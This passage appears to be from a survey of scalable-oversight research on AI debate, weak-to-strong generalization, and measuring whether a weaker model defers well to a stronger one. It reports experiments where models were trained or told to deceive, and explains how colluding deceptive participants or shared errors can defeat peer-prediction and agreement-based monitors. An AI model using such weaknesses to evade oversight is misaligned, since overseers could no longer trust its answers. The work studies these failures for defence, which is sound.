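The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' replies, which they used as a measure of general ability. On TruthfulQA, more capable models were better judges but not better debaters. A strong debater gains little because its opponent is equally strong. Two of the other three question sets gave similar results, and on the third, more capable models were not much better at either role. Each set had only 20 questions.

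These trends suggest that a wide gap is a problem mainly because the judge is weak, since stronger debaters were no harder to judge. Engels and colleagues estimate that the judge's success falls to 51.7 percent at a general gap of 400 points, then approaches 50 percent, the rate expected from picking a side at random, as the gap grows further. The estimate allows for oversight in stages, with each approved model judging the next, stronger one. It is also an extrapolation, because the strongest and weakest models tested were only 274 points apart.

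The large gains on ARC-AGI-2, where Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 percent of the puzzles and its partner 62.5 percent, do not contradict this, because Elasky and colleagues measured improvement over consultancy, while the Elo estimate concerns how often the judge is right. A large gap can leave a critic plenty of errors to point out, but it becomes a serious obstacle when the judge can no longer follow the objections, as may have happened with Gemma 7B.

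A judge in that position might do better if the strong models resolved their disagreement first. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two consultants worked through their disagreement step by step and presented a consensus. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judges' results by 6.3 percent on average and worsened those of two stronger groups by 3.7 and 2.8 percent. The paper's explanation is that weak judges find a consensus easier to verify than sophisticated competing arguments, while stronger judges can learn from the debate itself. But a consensus also requires the judge to trust the consultants more. If both make the same mistake, they have no disagreement to resolve, and the judge hears no objection.

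### Evidence in place of trust

Most of these gains seem to come from giving the judge something it can check, which reduces its need to defer. In an assigned debate between two copies of one model, the judge can't choose the more reliable source, because the same model argues both sides. Any accuracy above chance has to come from the judge's own knowledge or from what the debaters show it. Khan and colleagues varied which parts of the debate a language-model judge saw. It was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. The quotations let a judge without access to the story rely on the text itself instead of the debaters' account of it.

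A debate can even remove evidence that would help a judge defer well. Suppose a strong model picks the right answer 84 percent of the time. When it argues alone for its choice, a judge given this record has good reason to accept the answer, even if it can't follow the argument. If an equally able copy then argues for the alternative, and the judge isn't told which answer the model chose, the judge can't use the record to decide between them. A judge too weak to assess the arguments would be more accurate without the debate.

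The proposer–critic format avoids this problem, because the judge knows which answer the strong model proposed and whether the critic freely agrees. Suppose the proposer is right on 70 of 100 problems, and the critic endorses 66 of the right solutions and 15 of the wrong ones. An endorsed solution then has an 81 percent chance of being right, and a rejected one has a 21 percent chance. Even a judge that can check nothing could assign these probabilities. It would be calibrated and would have some discrimination, though all of that discrimination would come from the critic. The judge would need to know the critic's error rates, including how often the critic misses the proposer's mistakes. Such shared errors are a concern when the same model plays both roles, and the critics in the experiment erred mostly by endorsing wrong solutions.

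Elasky and colleagues collected verdicts instead of probabilities, so their results can't show whether any judge weighed the critic in this way. Comparing how judges respond to a critic's verdict with and without its reasons would help distinguish trusting the critic from checking its reasoning. If the reasons made no difference, the judge would be deferring, and the remaining question would be whether it deferred the right amount.

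## Strong models trained on weak models' labels

Research on *weak-to-strong generalization* reverses the setup of the experiments so far, in which a weaker model received a stronger model's answers. A small model labels a set of questions, and researchers train a large model to reproduce those labels, including the mistakes. The large model often ends up more accurate than the small one, in which case the small model would gain by deferring to the large model's answers.

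Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI devised the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study the same supervision problem that motivates debate. In it, a weak model takes the place of the human supervisor.

### Three training runs

In the first run, a small pre-trained model learns a task from correct labels and becomes the supervisor. It then labels questions it has not seen. In the second run, a large pre-trained model, the student, learns from the supervisor's labels. In the third, the same large model learns from correct labels instead, and its accuracy serves as a ceiling. If *W* is the supervisor's accuracy, *S* the student's and *C* the ceiling, the *performance gap recovered* is

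(S − W) / (C − W).

It is negative when the student does worse than its supervisor, 0 when the two perform equally, and 1 when the student reaches the ceiling.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pre-training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They tested the models on 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, chess puzzles with one best move, and *reward modelling*, which here means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred.

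| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Most successful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | An extra loss term for confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some narrow gaps | Training a series of intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the replies, without the preferences |

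Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but none of the additions worked in all of them. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions and less on chess.

A positive figure doesn't prove that the weak labels taught the student anything, because the formula compares the student with its supervisor and not with its own earlier performance. Some chess students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without any training on puzzles. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) therefore replaces *W* with the accuracy of the untrained student. In one of its pairings, on multiple-choice questions, the supervisor scored 52.6 percent, the untrained student 79.4 and the ceiling model 87.0. By the original formula, that student would have recovered 78 percent of the gap without learning anything from the labels. This matters for judging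 the training method but not for deference, which should depend on how accurate the student is and not on where its accuracy came from.

### Letting the student disagree

Plain training rewards the student for copying its supervisor, so with unlimited data the student should learn to imitate it perfectly. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the gap between the models was wide, the student's accuracy on reward modelling often rose at first and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. On language questions, stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding the peak requires the correct answers.

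Their extra loss term lets the student keep confident answers that contradict the labels. Let *w* be the supervisor's probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes" and *s* the student's. In each batch of training questions, let *h* be 1 for the half where *s* is highest and 0 for the rest. The *confidence loss* on one question is

(1 − α) · CE(s, w) + α · CE(s, h),

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a gap between a prediction and its target. This is equivalent to training the student towards the single target (1 − α)w + αh.

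Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 30 percent and the student gives it 90 percent, high enough for *h* to be 1. Plain training pulls the student towards 30 percent. The target is 65 percent when α is 0.5 and 82.5 percent when α is 0.75, the value used for the largest students. Once α reaches 0.5, the weak label can lower the student's confidence but can't by itself move the target to the other answer. The weak labels have more influence at the start, because α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training.

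The confidence loss raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language questions from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student, mainly by reducing how often the student copied the supervisor's mistakes. For small students, it was slightly worse than plain training. The method also assumes that half of the correct answers are "yes", so it suits balanced yes-or-no questions better than open-ended tasks.

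### The analogy with human supervision

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic about human supervisors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, because they learn from human writing. If trained on human labels, such a model might simply give the answer a person would give. The students in the experiment had not had similar practice at predicting small models, and larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did.

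The pre-training data also contained many examples of people doing similar tasks well. The weak labels may only have had to bring out an ability the student had learned from those examples, whereas nobody can supply examples of superhuman performance. A small image experiment avoids this problem by using DINO, a vision model pre-trained without labels. A classifier built on DINO was trained on labels from AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6 percent accuracy. The student reached 64.2 percent and the ceiling was 74.9 percent, so it still recovered 42 percent of the gap between AlexNet and the ceiling.

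The researchers also repeatedly checked their methods against correct answers during development, which people supervising a superhuman model could not do. They reduced this problem by holding back their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end.

### When the supervisor should adopt the student's answers

In a hypothetical test of 100 two-option questions, the supervisor gets 60 right, the student 75 and the ceiling model 90. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, or 50 percent of the gap. Suppose the supervisor and the student disagree on 25 questions. Exactly one of them is right on each of these, so the student's 15-point lead must come from these questions. The student is therefore right on 20 of them and the supervisor on 5.

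| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 55 | 5 |
| Supervisor wrong | 20 | 20 |

So the student is right in 80 percent of disagreements. In general, if the models disagree on a share *d* of two-option questions, the student is right in a share

1/2 + (S − W) / 2d

of those disagreements. By always adopting the student's answer, the supervisor would raise its score from 60 to 75. With perfect selection it would score 80, so headroom is 5 percent.

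The supervisor can't calculate the 80 percent figure without an answer key. It can count the 25 disagreements, but even if it knows that its own accuracy is 60 percent, the student's could be anywhere from 35 percent, if the supervisor is right in every disagreement, to 85 percent, if the student is. Marked questions would resolve this uncertainty, as they do for learned deferral rules, while estimates based on agreement alone need further assumptions.

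The rule for two conflicting answers would also give the wrong probabilities here, because it assumes independent errors and the student learned from the supervisor. If their errors were independent, the models would disagree on 45 questions, the student would be right on 67 percent of those, and the models' shared answers would be right 82 percent of the time. In the example, the student repeats half of its supervisor's 40 mistakes, so only 55 of their 75 shared answers, or 73 percent, are right. The student is more reliable when it disagrees with its supervisor than when it agrees.

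Burns and colleagues found that real students also repeated some of their supervisors' mistakes. After plain training, a student's agreement with its supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the two agreed on some wrong answers.

### Choosing which weak labels to use

If a student model would already answer a question correctly, training it on a weak model's label can't improve that answer and may make it worse. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) therefore trained the student to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, using ARC, a set of science questions with known answers. When the predicted probability exceeded 0.8, they trained the student on its own answer. Otherwise, they trained it on the weak supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

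The table gives accuracy in percent when GPT-2, a small model from 2019, supervised Qwen-14B, which has 14 billion parameters.

| | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (reading) | CosmosQA (commonsense reading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| Student, plain training | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| Student, confidence loss | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 |
| Student, selective labels | 83.3 | 68.6 | 75.1 |
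| Student, correct labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

The selective method did best on all three, but it recovered only 15 percent of the gap on BoolQ. The BoolQ student trained with the confidence loss was less accurate than its supervisor.

Selecting labels may account for only part of the improvement, since the student also trained on correctly labelled ARC questions. In an experiment with a better supervisor, Lang and colleagues kept this extra training but did not select labels. The extra training alone produced about three quarters of the full method's improvement over plain training on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and a little over a third on CosmosQA.

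The student's predictions of its own limits also carried over unevenly to other subjects. On the discrimination measure where guessing scores 0.5, the predictor trained on ARC scored 0.89 on SciQ, about 0.8 on BoolQ and CosmosQA, and 0.48 on school mathematics problems. The method would be useless on those mathematics problems, and a superhuman student would need it most on problems unlike the marked ones. Unlike the rule for two conflicting answers, the threshold also ignores how reliable the weak label is. A student with a 75 percent chance of being right would still train on a label with a 60 percent chance of being right.

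Uzunoğlu and colleagues estimated how reliable the weak labels were. They trained a small network to predict whether the supervisor's answer was correct, using the supervisor's internal activations as it finished the answer. The network learned from one marked set of multiple-choice questions and scored labels on other questions. With a 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor, the network had a discrimination score of 0.92 and a calibration error of 3 percentage points, and 98 percent of the labels it kept were correct.

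Students trained on the filtered labels did about as well as students trained on an equal number of correct labels. The difference was not statistically significant in five of eight pairings, while the filtered labels were better in one and the correct labels in two. Burns and colleagues had tried keeping the labels with the highest stated confidence and found that it helped only when the supervisor was right about 60 percent of the time, so the activations seem to contain information that stated confidence does not capture.

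A score like this could give *p*, the weaker model's chance of being right on a particular question, but not *a*, the stronger model's chance. The network also became less reliable when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess.

### Why students do not copy every error

Several theories explain how a student can avoid some of the errors in its labels. Their proofs concern models much simpler than language models.

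One explanation is that the labels teach the student a clue that the supervisor can't use. For example, a picture of a dog may show its face, its tail or both, and a supervisor might recognise only faces. The supervisor correctly labels pictures showing both, so the student can learn to recognise tails from them and then correct the supervisor's guesses on pictures showing only a tail. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proved a version of this for a linear image network supervising a two-layer one on artificial data. When the student was trained until it fitted every label, it lost the advantage, much as the OpenAI students did with long training.

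A student can also outperform its teacher without being more capable. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) used the same form of linear regression for both models and trained both to convergence. The student beat its teacher when the number of labels fell in an intermediate range. With too few labels the student missed the real pattern, and with too many it reproduced the teacher's noise. In a second setting, the student had more features than the teacher, and the number of features could be the limiting factor instead. When it was, the student beat its teacher only above a certain size, and extra labels helped. The exact ranges depend on strong assumptions about how the data vary.

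*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to pre-training. It analyses a task that depends on a single direction in the data. A student that starts from random settings learns nothing useful on this task, even from correct labels. Pre-training can place the student close enough to the right direction for imperfect labels to improve it, until the supervisor's bias stops further progress. The proof assumes normally distributed data with one dominant direction and a supervisor that is already partly right. In tests on hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pre-training of two families of language models, students surpassed their supervisors only after enough pre-training.

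In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) suggest that the labels might at that point pick out a feature the student has nearly learned already. Their proof covers two-layer networks and assumes that pre-training has narrowed the search to a small set of directions and that the supervisor is already closely aligned with the task. They confirmed the result on synthetic data.

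If pre-training is the main cause, the student's advantage over its supervisor depends on what the student already knew, which the supervisor can't learn from its own labels. The supervisor may not be able to rely on the student's stated confidence either. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's calibration error and concludes that the supervisor must be well calibrated for the student to be. A student may therefore learn misplaced confidence from its supervisor along with wrong answers.

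### A supervisor's accuracy and its value to a student

Disagreement between student and supervisor can be more informative when answers are numbers instead of options. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that, under certain assumptions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. If those assumptions are known to hold, disagreement shows that deferring to the student would help, even when there is no correct answer to check against.

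*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that two equally accurate supervisors can differ greatly in their value for training a student. The paper assumes squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its labels. Such a student absorbs the supervisor errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In one comparison, both supervisors had an average squared error of 5, but the student's was 3 with one and 6 with the other. These figures would arise, for instance, if each supervisor's error consisted of a part of size 4 and a part of size 1, the student absorbed only the smaller part from one supervisor and only the larger part from the other, and the student had an error of 2 even with perfect labels.

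Another of their examples is closer to deference. Each input has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v. The student can't represent *v*, so it learns 2u + z. The truth might be u/2 + v or its negative, −u/2 − v.

| Truth | Supervisor's squared error | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
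| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The supervisor should keep its own answers in the first case and adopt the student's in the second. But the inputs, the supervisor's labels and the student's answers are the same in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which decision is right.

A limited number of correct labels can be enough to choose among supervisors. Li and Cai prove that the number needed depends on how many differences between the supervisors' students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model is not linear in the labels, so their formulas don't apply to it directly.

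### The missing decision to defer

No model in these experiments decides whether to defer on a given question. The supervisor only produces labels and never receives the student's answers. Lang and colleagues do choose between the two models' answers question by question, but they do so during training, to determine when the stronger model should learn from the weaker one. The gap recovered measures how accurate the student becomes, not whether either model can estimate how reliable the other is.

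Researchers could add the missing step by giving the supervisor its student's answers to new questions and letting it choose.

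## Measuring deference when there is no answer key

Researchers would need to know which answers are right to score a weak supervisor that chooses between its own answers and its stronger student's. Experimenters have relied on an answer key in nearly every experiment so far. But a weaker model most needs a stronger one on questions whose answers nobody can check, and a sceptic can argue that calibrated deference can't be measured on those questions.

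If a weaker model gives a stronger model's answers an 85 percent chance of being right, researchers can't tell whether that estimate is calibrated without knowing how many of the answers are right. Substitutes for an answer key don't help, because the choice of substitute determines the result. A weaker model that always defers scores 100 percent if researchers grade against the stronger model's answers, and one that never defers scores 100 percent if they grade against its own.

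Using one model's answers to grade another makes the grades reflect the first model's mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used various models' answers as the key to a large multiple-choice test. Each judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked them wrong wherever they were right and it was not. It overrated less accurate models, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. A weaker model that assessed a stronger one this way would therefore defer too little.

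The sceptic's argument has exceptions. If a model changes its answer because a coin-toss adviser disagrees, it is deferring too much, whatever the right answer is. Chu and Huang could also calculate the best decision because they had specified how every partner behaved. Neither method works for a real adviser of unknown accuracy.

### What agreement can reveal

Suppose a weaker model is right on 70 percent of two-option questions, a stronger one is right on 80 percent, and their errors are independent. Out of every 100 questions, both are right on 56 and both are wrong on 6, so they agree on 62 percent. They would also agree on 62 percent if their accuracies were swapped. Comparing their answers therefore can't show which model should defer, however many questions they answer.

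It helps to rewrite each accuracy *a* as x = 2a − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If two models agree on a share *g* of questions, then

2g − 1 = x₁x₂.

Here 0.24 = 0.4 × 0.6. Many other pairs have the same product, including accuracies of 62 and 100 percent.

A third model adds one unknown and two equations. Suppose it is right 60 percent of the time, so it agrees with the weaker model on 54 percent of questions and with the stronger one on 56 percent. Writing e for 2g − 1, and numbering the models weaker, stronger and third,

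x₁² = e₁₂e₁₃ / e₂₃ = 0.24 × 0.08 / 0.12 = 0.16.

So x₁ is 0.4, and the weaker model's accuracy is 70 percent. The same calculation gives 80 percent for the stronger model, and neither estimate uses marked answers.

The formula gives squares, so it can't distinguish these models from three that are right 30, 20 and 40 percent of the time. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, resolve this by assuming that most of the models do better than chance. Their method also covers models that recognise one of the two answers better than the other. They prove that the method's estimates approach the true values as the number of questions grows, if errors are independent.

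The estimates can be rough when the third model barely beats chance. With 1,000 questions, the measured agreement between the weaker model and the third could easily be 1.6 percentage points too high or too low. That error alone would move the weaker model's estimated accuracy to about 74 or 66 percent.

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that questions with three or more options remove the need to assume that most models beat chance, if each model's wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options. For example, any two models that are each right on two thirds of three-option questions agree half the time, and so do any two models that are always wrong. But three models of the first kind all give the same answer on 31 percent of questions, compared with 25 percent for three of the second kind, so how often all three agree distinguishes the two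 groups.

Rozza and colleagues tested this approach on nine small language models and 1,560 questions. Their program starts with a guess at each model's reliability and uses it to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct. It then re-estimates each model's reliability from the probabilities of the answers that model gave, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. Weighting the models by these estimates gave 76.9 percent accuracy, 2.0 points more than the best single model. Weights fitted to marked answers did not do significantly better.

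However, a combined answer can be good even if the reliability estimates behind it are inaccurate. Rozza and colleagues caution that their estimates may not equal the models' real chances of being right. A weaker model needs those real chances to decide whether to defer.

### Shared errors

The three-model calculation fails badly when errors are not independent. Suppose the weaker model and the third learned from similar text, and both are wrong on the same 17 of 100 questions instead of the 12 expected by chance. Their accuracies haven't changed, but they agree on 64 percent of questions instead of 54. The stronger model's errors are still independent of theirs. The table gives the resulting estimates in percent.

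| Model | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with five extra shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 70 | 70 | 87 |
| Stronger | 80 | 80 | 66 |
| Third | 60 | 60 | 69 |

The weaker model would conclude that it should ignore the stronger one. Two extra shared errors would be enough to reverse the ranking, because the formula gives a higher estimated accuracy to whichever model agrees more often with the third. The problem could not be detected from the answers, since three independent models with accuracies of 87, 66 and 69 percent would produce exactly the same agreement rates.

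Real language models share many more errors than this. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. For 349 models on another test, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair with no publicly stated connection, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

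Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. This worries them because better models' mistakes are also harder to detect, so people may rely more on AI systems to check one another just as those systems' mistakes become more alike.

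Their measure of similarity compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If the models with accuracies of 70 and 80 percent agreed on 81 percent of questions, κ would be (0.81 − 0.62) / 0.38 = 0.5, which indicates a large overlap in their mistakes. If both models were right 90 percent of the time, independent errors alone would produce 82 percent agreement, and κ would be slightly negative. Agreement of 81 percent can therefore come from shared mistakes or from high accuracy. An answer key is needed to calculate the expected agreement and tell these cases apart.

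Adding more models helps less when their errors are correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models on numerical estimation questions. At that correlation, 30 answers carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models, so picking advisers from different families would not have solved the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss of information for a panel of language-model judges. Both studies needed correct labels to measure the loss.

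A more general model could allow for shared errors, but it has too many unknowns. *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) counts 8,191 separate and joint error rates for 13 classifiers, more than the agreement rates can determine. Researchers have to add an assumption, for example that the classifiers depend on one another as little as possible.

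Without such an assumption, the data give only a range of possible values, as *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) argues for language models. The supervisor that had only its own accuracy and its rate of disagreement with its student could likewise get only a range.

### A key that the weaker model cannot use

One reply to the sceptic is that the experimenter can have the answers even if the weaker model can't work them out. This is the idea behind *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and the experts then judge the results.

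*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version in which people were the weaker party and existing answer keys replaced the experts. The participants could question an Anthropic chatbot with 52 billion parameters as much as they liked. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, and the other answered questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words from the QuALITY collection, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the whole story. The table gives accuracy in percent and calibration error in percentage points.

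| | MMLU accuracy | MMLU calibration error | QuALITY accuracy | QuALITY calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 6 | 48.6 | 17 |
| Chatbot alone | 57.2 | 6 | 59.2 | 7 |
| Chatbot alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 16 | 66.9 | 17 |
| People with chatbot | 75.4 | 12 | 76.8 | 7 |

People using the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone, so they were not simply copying it. On MMLU, however, their calibration got worse, because their average confidence rose from 54 to 80 percent while their accuracy rose from 57 to 75 percent. When the researchers combined the participants' answers, 84 MMLU answers had the maximum confidence of 99 percent, but only 81 percent of those answers were right. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims that they could not check.

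Participants came to rely on the chatbot for facts but not for arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They also checked whether its answers were consistent by asking about each option in a separate conversation. With the stories, they asked for quotations and looked them up. Accuracy alone can't show how much of the improvement came from well-judged deference and how much from checking.

The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and five people per task. The researchers excluded one person from each group who did better alone than the chatbot. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which wouldn't be possible if nobody knew the answer. The participants seem to have learned little from this, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7 percent on average between the first and second halves of the work.

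The main weakness of sandwiching is that it relies on results carrying over to harder questions. Somebody could answer every question that has a key, and these questions may differ from unanswerable ones in ways that affect calibration. The deferral thresholds that small models learned from school science questions failed on questions about common misconceptions. Checkers that caught most of a weak solver's errors missed most of a strong solver's. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by setting a weaker model's trust on easy questions and testing that trust on progressively harder ones that still have keys. If the trust stays calibrated at every step, it may also stay calibrated on questions without keys, but researchers can only extrapolate to those.

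### Answers that arrive later

Researchers can also ask questions that nobody can answer yet. Two models might estimate the chance that a company will report a loss next quarter, or that a drug trial will succeed. Researchers then show the weaker model the stronger one's forecast, measure how far it moves its own estimate towards that forecast, and later use the outcome as the answer key. The answer can't leak beforehand because it doesn't exist yet, and the weaker model can't check the forecast against a known answer, just as it couldn't on a question beyond human ability.

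Such a test requires many questions because a single outcome is weak evidence. An event can fail to happen even though a 70 percent forecast was reasonable. To measure an accuracy of 80 percent to within five percentage points, researchers need about 250 independent outcomes, and they need more if many of the events depend on the same election or recession. By the time enough outcomes are known, developers may have replaced both models.

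Forecasts also cover only questions that eventually get an answer. A drug trial's result eventually becomes public, but no one may ever establish whether a long safety argument contains a hidden flaw. A weaker model that has learned how much to defer to a stronger model's forecasts may still defer too much or too little to that model's proofs.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict others

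*Peer prediction* scores answers without an answer key. It comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that honesty is the best strategy, and it rewards people for reports that nobody can verify. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted it to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, then judges how predictable their answers are. Despite its name, the expert can be far less capable than the participants. It calculates the probability it would have given to one participant's answer, the target. It then reads another participant's answer, the source, and calculates the probability of the target again. The source's score is

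log P(target | source) − log P(target).

Suppose the expert initially gives the target's answer a probability of 25 percent. If reading the source raises this to 50 percent, the source scores log 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 10 percent, the source scores about −0.92. The participants take turns in both roles, and each participant's final score is the average of its scores as a source.

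The method assumes that someone who understands a problem can often predict what others will say about it, including where they will go wrong. A deceptive or empty answer is less useful for prediction. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related, honest answering is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If the models' prior beliefs differ, the result still holds approximately when there are many participants and experts whose beliefs come from the same population.

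The tests used 37,079 questions from 85 subject areas. In one test, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using a 0.135-billion-parameter expert. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the direct verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

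In another test, participants were copies of one model, some told to answer honestly and others told to deceive. Qiu and colleagues measured how well the scores separated the two groups. A model judging the participants directly did worse than random guessing when they had 5 to 20 times as many parameters as it did. Peer prediction worked even when the participants were more than 100 times as large as the expert, and it generally worked better as the gap widened. The researchers suggest that a very weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so its prediction depends heavily on the source, and it is helped more by an honest source and misled more by a deceptive one.

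The trend has many exceptions. Across individual pairings, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44 to 81 percent of questions. The lowest figure came from an expert smaller than the participants, and the highest from a larger one. The gap is also measured as a ratio of parameter counts, which is only a rough guide to a difference in accuracy.

A more serious problem for deference is that honest answers can be wrong. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A direct judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues point out that such correlations tend to be low when one variable has only two values, as correctness does here. When they averaged scores and accuracy within each subject area, the correlation rose to 0.50, but it ranged from 0.82 in biology to −0.56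 in general knowledge. The scores may therefore help a weaker model decide which adviser to trust in biology, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

The theory covers a single participant deceiving while the others are honest, not a group that colludes. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, the scores favoured deception once at least two of the four were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, they mostly still favoured honesty. Shared errors pose a similar threat even without deception, because a mistake that several participants make predicts the others' answers well.

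Peer prediction also can't directly score a decision to defer. If a weaker model copies the stronger model's answer and is then scored too, its answer will predict the stronger model's extremely well, so it would earn a high score whether or not copying was wise. Researchers could avoid this by scoring only answers the models gave before seeing one another's, but then they would be assessing the advisers, not the decision to defer. The scores are also relative, so a weaker model would need some answers marked right or wrong to convert the scores into the probability that an adviser is right.

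### A second model's surprise

A simpler signal comes from how unexpected one model finds another's answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model answer a question and a second model, the verifier, read the answer without writing anything. The verifier gives each token of the answer a probability. *Cross-model perplexity* is

exp(−average log-probability per token).

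If the verifier gives a one-token answer a probability of 50 percent, the answer's perplexity is 2, and if it gives 1 percent, the perplexity is 100. A related measure, *cross-model entropy*, is the verifier's uncertainty at each position, regardless of which token the answer contains.

The table gives average discrimination scores, where guessing scores 0.5. The last column uses the answering model's own uncertainty.

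| Test | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy | Own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.73 | not stated for all pairs | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA with a source text | below the other two | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA without one | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The clearest gain is on MMLU, where models often gave wrong answers with confidence. A verifier that doesn't share those errors can expose them even when the answering model's own uncertainty can't. Asking the verifier whether the answer was correct hardly beat guessing on MMLU. Having it answer the question itself and comparing the two answers did as well as perplexity on MMLU and far better on GSM8K, where it scored 0.90, but this takes more computation. A weaker model that has already answered the question can make the comparison without the extra computation.

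These results provide little evidence about how well a weaker model can judge a stronger one, because in every pair the verifier was at least as accurate as the model it checked. On MMLU, the size of the verifier's accuracy advantage made no measurable difference, and Gorbett and Jana conclude that differences in training can matter more than superior ability. But in one pair on TriviaQA, where the verifier was only one percentage point more accurate, perplexity scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana expect the signal to weaken when the verifier is the less accurate model, and they attribute its failures to errors that both models share.

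Even a good discrimination score would not by itself justify overriding a stronger model. In the example with accuracies of 70 and 80 percent, the weaker model disagrees with 30 percent of the stronger model's right answers and 70 percent of its wrong ones. Disagreement as a warning therefore has a discrimination score of 0.70, close to the MMLU result, yet the stronger model is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements.

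### What an adequate test would report

A test of deference should therefore report its results for disagreements separately. In the same example, a weaker model that gives every answer from the stronger one an 80 percent chance of being right is perfectly calibrated overall. But the stronger model is right 90 percent of the time when the two agree and 63 percent when they disagree. The 80 percent estimate is therefore 17 points too high on the disagreements, which are the only questions where deferring changes the answer. Discrimination scores can mislead in the same way, because a model can score 0.70 just by detecting whether the two answers differ. The test should instead measure how well the weaker model separates the 24 disagreements where the stronger model is right from the 14 where it is wrong.

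Those 14 questions are the headroom. In this example, never deferring would score 70, always deferring 80, and perfect selection 94. A weaker model that scores 83 beats both simple policies and gains 3 of the 14 available points.

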